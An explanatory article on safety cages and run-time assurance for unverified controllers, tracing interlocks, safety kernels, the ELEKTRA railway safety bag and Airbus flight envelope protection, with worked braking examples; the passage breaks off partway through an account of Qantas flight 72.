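# Safety cages for black-box controllers: their history in robotics, aerospace and cyber-physical control

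## What a safety cage does and why engineers need one

A safety cage is a mechanism outside a controller that monitors both the controller's commands and the machine that carries them out, and intervenes when either becomes dangerous. It is meant to make the controller's mistakes harmless without improving the controller itself. Engineers use a cage when they cannot fully verify the controller, which may be a neural network, a very large program or a human pilot, and they keep the cage small enough to check thoroughly. Forms of safety cage have existed since the 1980s in railways, aircraft and robots, and later in cars. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, use the term for mechanisms around black boxes, which are components whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose inner workings nobody understands well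 enough to prove safe.

### One command through the loop

Suppose a driverless vehicle is rolling towards a wall. Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state is a set of numbers that is enough to predict its motion, here its speed and its distance from the wall. Sensors measure the state, say, ten times a second. The primary controller, which is capable but unverified, turns each measurement into a command, such as "accelerate at 2 m/s²". An ordinary control loop would send that command straight to the motor.

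In a caged loop, the controller's command goes to the monitor first. The monitor calculates where the command would put the vehicle a tenth of a second later and checks whether full braking from that point would still stop it short of the wall. If so, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The backup can be a second, simpler control program or a single fixed manoeuvre, which in this example is full braking. Either way, one command reaches the vehicle, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again to start the next cycle.

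In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) define the cage in general terms as a function that takes the state and the desired command and returns the actual command. The function must first keep the machine safe and, only within that limit, stay as close as possible to what the primary controller requested. Because the function does not depend on how the primary controller works internally, engineers can retrain or replace that controller without verifying the cage again, and a person can take its place. Any guarantee covers the whole system whichever controller is in use. However, it applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues add that it lapses when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

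### Why testing beforehand is not enough

The obvious alternative is offline verification, which uses proof, analysis or testing to show that the controller meets its requirements before it is used. In the most demanding applications, the requirement is too strict for testing to confirm. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a figure like this comes from dividing a target of less than one accident in ten million hours among the hundred or so potentially fatal failure conditions that a large aircraft is assumed to have.

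To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the controller for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. If the controller fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than λ, the test must be long enough that a controller with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without failing. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the result as a rule of thumb: supporting a rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. Ten thousand copies running day and night would still need 34 years, and if an engineer repaired a fault during that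 time, the count would restart from zero because the repaired program is a new program.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this size prompted their own paper on the subject, submitted in 1990. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They started from a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for one failure is 114 years. Because a single failure is poor evidence, they also considered a test that runs until the third failure, which would take an expected 342 years.

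Butler and Finelli also examined two proposed ways around the problem. One was to measure how reliability grows as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. They took data from a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth, fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to the required level. The line reached that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program in real time.

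The other route was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of the program and the versions vote on the output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testers cannot rule out rarer joint failures either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

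Ladkin and Littlewood insist that hours of testing count as evidence only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones and the testers detected every failure. To show how a hidden influence can spoil such evidence, they describe a developer who assured assessors that his software did not depend on satellite navigation in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

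The alternative to testing a controller is to prove how it will behave, which requires a structure that engineers can reason about. A hand-written speed controller may consist of one equation with two or three constants, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can work out its behaviour from the equation. Kuutti and colleagues trained two neural networks to follow another car. The larger has four inputs and three layers of fifty neurons, which is tiny by current standards but still gives it about 5,400 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything by itself. The smaller has a single layer of ten neurons and about sixty adjustable numbers. In simulation, the smaller network followed the car ahead properly in ordinary traffic and on wet roads. When the car ahead braked hard, which had never happened in the training data, the network first slowed its own car and then accelerated into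 the one ahead. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge the work on proving properties of neural networks, but judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees.

A cage appears to make the required reliability much easier to demonstrate by testing. Suppose the primary controller issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, and the cage fails to stop one such command in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one dangerous failure in a billion hours. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, supporting the two claims takes 300,000 failure-free hours and 30,000 successful interventions, which a well-funded test programme could manage. But the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies equally here, because a single frozen sensor can feed the same wrong number to the controller and the cage. The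 better argument for a cage is its simplicity. It only has to prevent dangerous commands from taking effect, without regard to comfort, speed or fuel, so engineers have some hope of proving that it works. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a cage should add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot substitute for it.

### The constraint set and the safe set

The constraint set contains all states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of this set may intervene too late. For the vehicle and the wall, the set includes every position short of the wall, at any speed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, even though it can no longer avoid a crash.

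The safe set, which aerospace engineers often call the safety envelope, is the smaller set of states from which the machine can stay inside the constraint set forever, given its physical limits. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone is still inside the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set.

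For a braking vehicle the safe set is a matter of school physics. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Say it is 50 m from the wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Its highest safe speed is then

v = √(2 · 5 · 50) = 22.4 m/s,

or about 80 km/h. At 25 m/s it would need 62.5 m, so the crash is already certain although the wall is still 50 m away.

This boundary is worth guarding because the safe set is invariant: a machine that starts inside it can always stay there. The vehicle's safe states are those where v² is no greater than 2 · 5 · d, with d the distance left. Under full braking, v² falls by 10 for every metre travelled, and so does the right-hand side, so if the inequality holds when braking begins, it holds until the vehicle stops. Invariance therefore lets a cage keep the machine safe indefinitely while checking only one step ahead. The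 monitor passes a command only if the next state is in the safe set, and the backup manoeuvre is available from every state in that set.

Real brakes do not bite at once. If half a second passes between the moment the monitor detects the danger and the moment the brakes take hold, the vehicle covers 0.5v metres at full speed first, and the condition becomes

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 50.

The highest safe speed drops to 20 m/s: 10 m of delay, then 40 m of braking.

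On a wet or icy road, the tyres might deliver only 2.5 m/s². The cage's calculation still uses 5 m/s², so it lets the vehicle approach at 20 m/s until it is 50 m from the wall before intervening. The vehicle travels 10 m during the delay. Over the remaining 40 m, the weaker braking reduces the squared speed by 2 · 2.5 · 40 = 200, from 400 to 200, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The monitor has applied its rule correctly, the software has no bug, and the proof of invariance is still valid for a road that allows braking at 5 m/s².

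### What the cage takes on trust

The wrong friction value is one of four ways this small cage can fail. Each row below starts from the same situation, a speed of 20 m/s and a supposed distance of 50 m, and makes one assumption false.

| What the cage relies on | What is wrong | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The right limit | The road allows 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 | 14 m/s |
| A true measurement | The wall is 45 m away when the sensor reads 50 | 7 m/s |
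| Enough time | The brakes take hold after 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 10 m/s |
| A backup that works | The brakes do not respond | 20 m/s |

None of the four has anything to do with the primary controller. A cage lets engineers rely on a few facts about the physical world instead of trusting the black box. This is usually an improvement, because they can measure friction, test brakes and time a computer, whereas they can't tell whether the black box will act sensibly by inspecting its 5,400 numbers. But the cage still depends on the physical facts being right. Hsu and colleagues make a similar point in answer to the common complaint that safety guarantees promise the impossible. They say that a guarantee rules out a particular class of failure under stated conditions, and it doesn't apply outside them.

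If the cage always assumes the worst-case deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the highest safe speed at 50 m is 14.6 m/s. The vehicle then stops in time on either road, but drives more slowly than it needs to on the dry one. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning produces a vehicle that never moves. Hsu and colleagues note that the set of all collision-free positions at rest is a valid safe set, but that customers would return a robot confined to it. The hard part is finding a safe set large enough to be useful.

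For a vehicle and a wall, the formula above describes the largest possible safe set exactly. An aircraft has many more state variables, and computing its safe set in advance may be infeasible. Designers then have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle, starting from the state to which the current command would lead. The monitor checks that the simulated path stays clear of danger and ends in a harmless state, such as a standstill or level circling flight. Using a precomputed set takes little computation during operation. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

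### Clamp, switch and filter

When the monitor finds a command dangerous, the cage can respond in one of three ways. A clamp caps the command, a switch discards it and hands control to the backup controller, and a filter replaces it with the nearest safe command.

The vehicle example shows how a switch, a filter and a clamp differ. Suppose the vehicle is 50 m from the wall, travelling at 21.8 m/s, with brakes that act instantly, so the highest safe speed at that distance is 22.4 m/s. The primary controller outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s², which would put the vehicle outside the safe set a tenth of a second later. A switch applies the full 5 m/s² of braking instead. A filter calculates that an acceleration of just under 0.7 m/s² would keep the vehicle on the edge of the safe set, and sends that value. A clamp with a fixed cap of 1 m/s² would leave the vehicle going very slightly too fast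 to stop before the wall.

That last result is typical of fixed caps. They are the easiest kind of cage to build and check, but a single limit has to suit the worst state the machine may be in. The alternative is a limit that varies with the state, which Kuutti and colleagues chose. Their cage computes a minimum brake pressure from the time gap to the car ahead and the time to collision at current speeds. It then sends either the network's brake command or this minimum, whichever is stronger.

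A switch needs only one trustworthy manoeuvre, which makes it attractive to certifiers, but it is abrupt. If it hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may flip between the two controllers many times a second, which wears out the actuators and shakes the passengers. Many designs therefore latch, meaning that the backup controller keeps control until a separate release condition holds. Filters avoid the jolt but need more computation and a more detailed model. In the wall example the benefit is small, since a tenth of a second later the vehicle is on the edge of the safe set and has only full braking left. The benefit is larger when the machine has other safe moves, such as steering, and when the filter starts to act before the edge, as it does with the barrier functions of the 2010s.

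### False alarms and missed dangers

A cage can intervene when no danger is near, which is called a nuisance activation, or fail to intervene when danger is near, which is called a missed detection. Both can happen with the vehicle at 50 m and 18 m/s, with the half-second delay. On a dry road it needs 41 m to stop, so a cage that assumes 2.5 m/s² and brakes hard causes a nuisance activation. On the icy road it needs 74 m, so a cage that assumes 5 m/s² does nothing while the crash becomes unavoidable, which is a missed detection. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Only better information, in this case a measurement of the road surface, reduces both.

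Which error matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter aircraft. A lift door that fails to detect a person in its way can injure someone, while a door that reopens without cause only delays passengers by a few seconds. A false alarm is much more serious in a fighter, because it makes the aircraft pull up by itself in the middle of a mission. People who can switch a cage off will also do so if it bothers them often enough, a risk that no formula for the safe set includes.

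Not every controller needs a cage. A cage adds hardware and software that can fail, evidence that a certifier has to read, and another point of entry for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. A cage becomes worth considering when the task is critical, only a complex controller can do it, and nobody can certify that controller by the usual means.

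Engineers in several fields faced those conditions and invented the cage independently. Railway engineers called it a safety bag, and software engineers called it a safety kernel. In the 1990s, computer scientists built the Simplex architecture, which switches to a simpler, verified controller. Aerospace engineers call the idea run-time assurance, and control theorists call it a safety filter. Hsu and colleagues attribute this reinvention to differences in vocabulary and background between research communities.

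## The 1980s and early 1990s: interlocks, safety kernels and the railway safety bag

The railway safety bag and the software safety kernel grew out of an older engineering practice of keeping the equipment that protects a machine separate from the equipment that runs it. In a nineteenth-century signal box, metal bars between the levers stopped a signalman from clearing a signal until he had set the points, the movable rails that decide which track a train takes. A nuclear plant has a protection system used only to monitor certain measurements and shut the reactor down if they go out of range.

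In *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1993) sorts such mechanisms by what they do. A lockin holds a system in safe states, a lockout keeps it out of hazardous ones, and an interlock enforces an order of events, such as "not A until B has happened". A familiar interlock is the switch that cuts the current when someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment.

Programmers can write software versions of all these, but safety can depend on details such as a program's starting values. Rushby borrows an example from the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A reactor protection program compares each plant measurement with its limit, marks those beyond the limit as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down when certain combinations have tripped. The obvious program starts with every measurement marked as normal. If it stalls partway through the list, the measurements it has not reached still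 count as normal, and the reactor may keep running when it should stop. Leveson's version starts with every measurement marked as tripped and clears each one only after checking it. A stall then causes a needless shutdown, which Rushby describes as leaving the plant "unreliable, but not unsafe".

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Eleven were installed in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Most of what the public knows about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

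The machine gave two kinds of treatment with one electron beam. For electron treatment, a weak beam went straight to the patient, and magnets spread it over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, a far more intense beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The hazard was that the intense beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. Feitelson, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a set of lecture slides about the article, attributes the overdoses to race conditions in reading the operator's input. A race condition is a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Ordinary testing easily misses it because the same keystrokes typed a little more slowly may do no harm.

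The Therac-20, an earlier model than the Therac-25, contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. Its hardware interlocks limited the effects of that error, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. The Therac-25 relied on the controlling computer alone and had no interlocks or supervisory circuits to catch a software fault, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015).

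The interlocks had therefore made the old software look better than it was. Years of treatment without a serious accident were evidence about the program and the interlocks together, but gave engineers very little evidence of how the program would behave alone. By Ladkin and Littlewood's standard, that evidence no longer applied once the designers removed the interlocks.

Fixing software faults one at a time did not solve the problem either. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. Leveson and Turner report that a woman treated on it that December developed striped reddening of the skin on her hip. Nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until investigators understood the later accidents.

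The missing safeguard would have been a simple rule allowing the intense beam only when the turntable was in the X-ray position. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, cites the case as proof that serious violations happen even when the safety rule is simple and well understood. The wider history is less certain because nobody officially investigated the accidents, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists on how the manufacturer developed and managed the software. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software still often controls the hardware backups that remain.

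### What a kernel can guarantee

If protection was going to move into software, engineers needed to know whether a program could give the same assurance as a switch. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, addressed this question at a symposium in Glasgow in October 1986. He took his model from computer security. In 1972 the Anderson panel had recommended that every access to protected data pass through one small mechanism. The mechanism had to be correct and simple enough to analyse completely, complete so that no access could bypass it, and tamper-proof. A security kernel is a stripped-down operating system that meets these requirements, and everything outside it can be untrusted. Ammann explains that designers of such kernels assume a malicious adversary wrote the rest of the software.

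Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that the same structure can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission. A system commits such a fault when it does something it should not, such as showing green to two crossing streams of traffic. A fault of omission occurs when the system fails to do something required, such as when it leaves a traffic light red for ever.

The difference follows from what a proof about a kernel has to show. Let P be a statement that must always be true, for instance "of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light". Let op be the set of operations that software can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and op* the set of all sequences of them. Ammann gives Rushby's requirement as

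∀α ∈ op* : P(α),

which means that P holds after every sequence of operations α, however long or strange. No one could test all these sequences. But if only the kernel can change the lights, operations outside it have no effect on P. An engineer then has to prove only that P is true at the start and that each kernel operation keeps it true. With four operations in the kernel, that makes five proofs, and they remain valid whether the rest of the software is ten lines long or ten million. The reasoning is the same as for the invariant safe set of the braking vehicle, applied to a program.

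Now let P be "a waiting car eventually gets a green light". In one possible sequence, the application never requests a green light, so P is false, and the kernel cannot change this by blocking. In his 1993 survey, Rushby explains more generally that a kernel influences the software above it only through the facilities it does not provide. For example, it can enforce the order "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot make the aiming process aim properly.

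To turn the light green itself, the kernel would need information about which cars are waiting, how long each direction has had a green light and what the traffic engineer wants. Each addition would make the kernel more like the controller that nobody could verify.

A kernel can enforce a rule if and only if the rule concerns things the kernel controls and nothing outside the kernel can make the rule false. Ammann applied these conditions to traffic lights, which are hard to control safely. A controller's source code could exceed ten megabytes, and in an experiment he cites, most versions of a traffic-light program contained hidden safety faults.

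His kernel controls the commands to the lamps, so on its own it can't prevent a short circuit from lighting two conflicting greens when every command is correct. Real traffic lights already had a separate hardware device, the Malfunction Management Unit, which checks the signals themselves and forces the junction into a safe flashing mode if they conflict.

Ammann argued for having both the hardware unit and a kernel inside the controller, because the hardware unit has less information. It applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction, measured from the start of yellow in one direction to green in a conflicting one. An engineer might require six seconds at a particular junction, four of yellow and two with the conflicting lights red. If faulty software allows only five, the hardware unit accepts it. The kernel has the junction's own settings and can block the early green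 before any driver sees it. But it shares a computer with the software it checks, so it is less independent than the hardware unit. Designers of later cages have also had to choose between giving the checker more information and keeping it separate from the system it checks.

Even a small checker is hard to get right. Software verification usually shows that a lower layer of a program does everything the layer above it needs, but not that it does nothing else. Rushby gives the example of a layer that would pass such a proof even though it also copies files to places where they should not go. To exclude such faults of commission, engineers have to verify the finished implementation directly, not just its specification.

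He also recounts a case in which authorising the release of certain weapons depended on many code sequences. Analysts treated the codes as independent and put the probability of an accidental release below 2⁻⁴²⁹. But the program's comparisons all relied on the same processor bit, and if that bit stuck at zero, every comparison would succeed regardless of the data.

### Knight and Wika's two machines

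John Knight and Kevin Wika, at the University of Virginia, studied how many real safety requirements a safety kernel could enforce. Several researchers had proposed such kernels, but most of their designs provided checks that worked only if the application used them properly. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika followed Rushby in requiring the kernel to enforce safety requirements whatever the application did.

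Knight and Wika worked on two machines. One was the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental device for brain surgery in which six superconducting electromagnets pull a small magnet called a seed through the brain to a tumour while X-ray cameras track it. The other was the university's two-megawatt research reactor. They identified 42 safety rules for the surgical device and, in a preliminary count, 43 for the reactor. The rules below are theirs, arranged by how much a kernel would need in order to enforce them.

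| Rule | Machine | What the kernel needs |
|---|---|---|
| The requested coil current stays between −100 and +100 amperes | Surgery | The command |
| An X-ray source is off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again | Surgery | The command and a clock |
| The X-ray dose stays below 100 millirem per operation | Surgery | A running total |
| Coil currents stay within 5 amperes of the predicted value | Surgery | Measurements and a model of the coils |
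| Coil currents go to zero if the seed moves faster than 2 mm/s | Surgery | A reliable estimate of the seed's speed |
| The regulating rod is adjusted at least once a second to suit the power output | Reactor | An action by the control software |

The first rule is a plain clamp, but the rule on the seed's speed depends on a vision system to locate the seed in the cameras' images. If that system reports a wrong position, the kernel can apply the rule correctly and still leave the current on. Another of the 42 rules sets the currents to zero when the vision system loses the seed, but this helps only if the system detects the loss.

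The last rule in the table requires an action, so breaking it is a fault of omission. A kernel can't work out the right adjustment without becoming a reactor controller, but it can detect that a second has passed without one and drop the reactor's three emergency control rods. This turns a missing action into a shutdown, much as Leveson's protection program did by starting with every measurement tripped. It works because a reactor can be shut down. Rushby names aircraft flight control as the standard example of a task with no safe alternative to normal service. A cage for an aircraft must therefore include something that can fly it, such as the simple backup controller Lui Sha later argued for.

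Knight and Wika sorted the rules into twelve categories by where each failure sits in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. Their prototype was to enforce only the six categories closest to the devices, because the devices actually cause the harm. Enforcing the rest would have brought smaller benefits and had drawbacks in expense, speed and quality assurance. Wika's 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, likewise claims that enforcement is feasible for a "significant set" of rules, those directly related to the operation of devices.

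That restriction leaves many hazards unchecked. One surgical rule requires checking, before the seed moves, that the currents will push it within five degrees of the desired direction. But other software sets that direction, and if the plan is wrong, the seed can move slowly into healthy tissue, at permitted currents and in exactly the intended direction.

The software around the kernel was another difficulty. The surgical device needed networks, windowing systems and high-performance displays, some of which might be bought ready-made. Wika and Knight (1994), in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, say that working on a real system made them recognise that a kernel would have to coexist with a large amount of potentially unreliable software. Such software makes the Anderson panel's requirements much harder to meet, because a fault in the operating system could overwrite the kernel's memory or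 keep it from running on time. Wika accordingly limits the claim of reliable enforcement to "certain component failures". The worry persisted, and Casimiro (2017) used a separate hardware monitor to check during operation that a later safety kernel was performing its functions.

A kernel can also fail because its rules are wrong, and experience suggests that mistakes are more likely in the rules than in the code. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents had come from faulty requirements, such as unhandled conditions. Rushby cites a study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft in which testing revealed 197 potentially serious software faults. Only three were coding errors, and the other 194 were in the specifications of functions and interfaces. If the same people had written a kernel's rules from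 the same specifications, the kernel would have enforced many of these mistakes.

### The safety bag in ELEKTRA

Railways put a checker of this kind into regular service before Knight and Wika published their results. In 1985 the Austrian signalling company that became Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking. An interlocking moves points and clears signals at a station while preventing any combination that could let trains collide.

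Engineers usually made such a computer safe by duplicating it. *Microprocessors in Fail Safe Systems* (Shook, 1986) describes designs in which two or more processors run the control logic and check each other's results. This catches a processor that breaks down or miscalculates. But if all the processors run the same program, a mistake in that program gives them the same wrong answer, and the comparison doesn't detect it.

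ELEKTRA instead had two channels of different design. One computed the commands, and the other, the safety bag, checked each command against safety rules before it took effect. Unlike the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the two channels solved different problems. The safety bag's problem was easier, since deciding whether a given signal may turn green takes less work than planning a station's traffic. Both channels still depended on people's understanding of the same railway regulations.

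Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, specified the checker as a production system, a program made of if-then rules that apply whenever their conditions match the facts in a database. Production systems were a standard artificial intelligence technique at the time. They wrote the checker in OPS83, a language for such programs, and were building a complete prototype with about 100 to 200 rules. In ELEKTRA, then, an AI program supervised a control program, whereas most later cages supervise an AI controller. The technique suited the job because each rule could state one safety requirement, which a signalling engineer could compare with the regulations.

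Suppose a dispatcher at a simplified station requests a route for a passenger train from signal A, over points 3, to platform 2. The request passes through both channels.

1. The control channel looks up the route and finds that points 3 lie to the right, when the train needs them to the left. It issues a command to move them.
2. The safety bag applies its rule for points, which may move only if no train is standing on them and no other route has locked them. Both conditions hold, so the command goes through.
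3. Once a sensor confirms the new position, the control channel locks the points and issues a command to clear signal A.
4. The safety bag applies its rule for signals. Every section of track on the route must be empty, all the points must be in position and locked, and no conflicting route may be active.

Now suppose that a bug has made the control channel overlook a freight train with a route across the same track. The safety bag's database contains the freight route, so the fourth check fails and signal A stays red. The passenger train waits until someone resolves the conflict.

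The safety bag needs no backup controller here, because it only has to block the green command and a red signal is safe. In Rushby's terms, it prevents a fault of commission. A control channel that never cleared any signal would pass every check, even though no train could move. The safety bag would also fail to detect a stray wagon if the only sensor on that section reported the track as empty.

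The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989. By 1995, about fifteen were running and the company was installing more (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*). The two different channels were meant to ensure safety, while three active copies of the hardware kept the trains running when a component failed. A failed copy could recover while the others continued to operate.

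Six years of service can support only a modest claim about dangerous failures. Even if all fifteen systems had run since 1989 without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated 90 years of operation, or about 790,000 hours. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, this supports a rate of no more than one dangerous failure in about 260,000 hours, with 95% confidence. Anyone who wanted to claim a much lower rate would have had to argue from the design of the two channels and the content of the rules.

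## From 1988: flight envelope protection in airliners

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, a year before ELEKTRA, with a safety cage around its pilots' commands. In its fly-by-wire system, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Because every command passes through the computers, Airbus programmed them to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it remains controllable and intact. The primary controller here is the pilot, and nobody can prove that a tired or startled pilot will never pull too hard.

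Unlike the railway safety bag, which can just refuse dangerous commands, an airliner's protection must sometimes also move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. If it acts on false measurements, it can put a healthy aircraft into a dive.

### The limits in normal law

A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, a pilots' reference that draws on Airbus's training manual, lists five protections in normal law, which applies when everything works. If too many components fail, the computers fall back to alternate law, which keeps only some of the protections, and then to direct law, which has none.

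| Quantity | Limit in normal law | In alternate law |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Just below the stall | No limit, only a warning |
| Bank | 67° | No limit |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | No limit |
| Speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed | No limit, only a warning |
| Load factor (flaps retracted) | Between −1 and 2.5 g | Same limit |

The load factor is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. In a level turn at bank angle φ, it equals 1/cos φ. At the bank limit of 67° it is about 2.6, which is close to the load limit.

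The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift increases with this angle until the airflow separates from the wing, which then stalls and loses much of its lift. The protection uses two thresholds below the stalling angle, AlphaProt and the slightly higher AlphaMax. The *Interim Report* (2015) on an A321 by the BFU, the German accident investigators, and FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, documentation for a flight simulator, describe what happens when a pilot flying slowly pulls the stick all the way back and holds it there.

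1. At first the stick commands a load factor. The elevators raise the nose, and the angle of attack grows.
2. Once the angle passes AlphaProt, the stick commands an angle of attack instead. The centred stick now means AlphaProt and the fully pulled stick means AlphaMax. The automatic trim, which normally adjusts the tailplane so that the pilot need not keep pulling, stops moving it in the nose-up direction. The bank limit drops from 67° to 45°, since a steep turn needs more lift.
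3. At a further threshold, called alpha floor, the automatic throttle applies go-around thrust.
4. The aircraft settles at AlphaMax and keeps flying, however long the pilot pulls. If the pilot lets go, the computers lower the nose until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt.

This is a clamp, in the sense used for the vehicle and the wall, with a limit that varies with the state. On the A321 that the BFU investigated, AlphaProt was 4.2° and AlphaMax 5.8° at Mach 0.675, or 67.5% of the speed of sound. Both thresholds fall as the aircraft flies faster.

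Airbus (2023) describes the protections as embedded in the control laws, so they run on the same computers and use the same sensors as ordinary steering. This gives them plenty of information but little independence from the steering functions, much like the kernel that Ammann placed inside a traffic-light controller.

### When the sensors disagree

An A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow, and each feeds its own air data unit. The flight control computers compare the three values and reject any unit whose value differs too much from the others. According to Airbus, normal law and its protections remain active after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of the protections. Engineers later added self-checks to the automatic ground-collision avoidance system in fighter jets for a similar purpose.

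Alternate law gives the pilot much less help. FlyByWire describes a function that lowers the nose when the speed gets too low, but the pilot can overrule it with the stick, so the aircraft can stall. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers changed to alternate law. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The computers had correctly detected that their speed data were unreliable, but the change of law removed the stall protection while the crew was confused and needed it.

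Keeping the protection active when the sensor data is doubtful can also be dangerous, so designers have to choose how far the sensors can disagree before it turns off. No threshold helps when two sensors give the same wrong value, because the comparison then selects that value over the correct one.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Boeing chose a different design for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, which entered service in 1995. Its limits are soft, meaning that they resist the pilot but can be overridden. Beyond 35° of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower turn, but a pilot who keeps turning it against that force can bank more steeply. Near the stall, the computers stop trimming nose-up, so the pilot has to pull harder and harder to slow down further.

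The argument for Airbus's hard limits is that they let a pilot use the aircraft's full performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get close to the most lift the wing can produce, without stalling or overloading the structure. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull, and may pull too little or too much.

The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times its limit load, so an aircraft limited to 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g. A hard limit prevents pilots from using that reserve, even when bending the aircraft would be better than hitting the ground. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet near San Francisco and pulled about 5 g during the recovery. It was badly damaged but landed, and nobody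 died. The case only partly supports soft limits, because hard limits on bank and angle of attack might well have prevented the fall.

The dispute over hard and soft limits is about whether the pilot or the protection system is more likely to be wrong when they conflict. The pilot rarely has a good reason to exceed the limit if the sensors are right. If the sensors are wrong, a soft limit should make the controls heavy but still let the pilot overpower them, whereas a hard limit can put the aircraft into a dive that the pilot can't stop.

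### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board pitched nose-down twice in calm, clear weather. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced both movements to one faulty air data unit and a gap in the program that filtered its output (*In-flight upset*, 2011).

Three such units supplied angles of attack to the flight control computers, which processed them 25 times a second.

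1. The computers compared each value with the middle one of the three. If a value stayed too far away for more than one second, they ignored that source for the rest of the flight.
2. To steer the aircraft, they used the average of values 1 and 2. The middle value would have been the usual choice, but sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft flies slightly sideways both can be wrong together.
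3. If value 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of values 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with anything or limiting how fast it could change.

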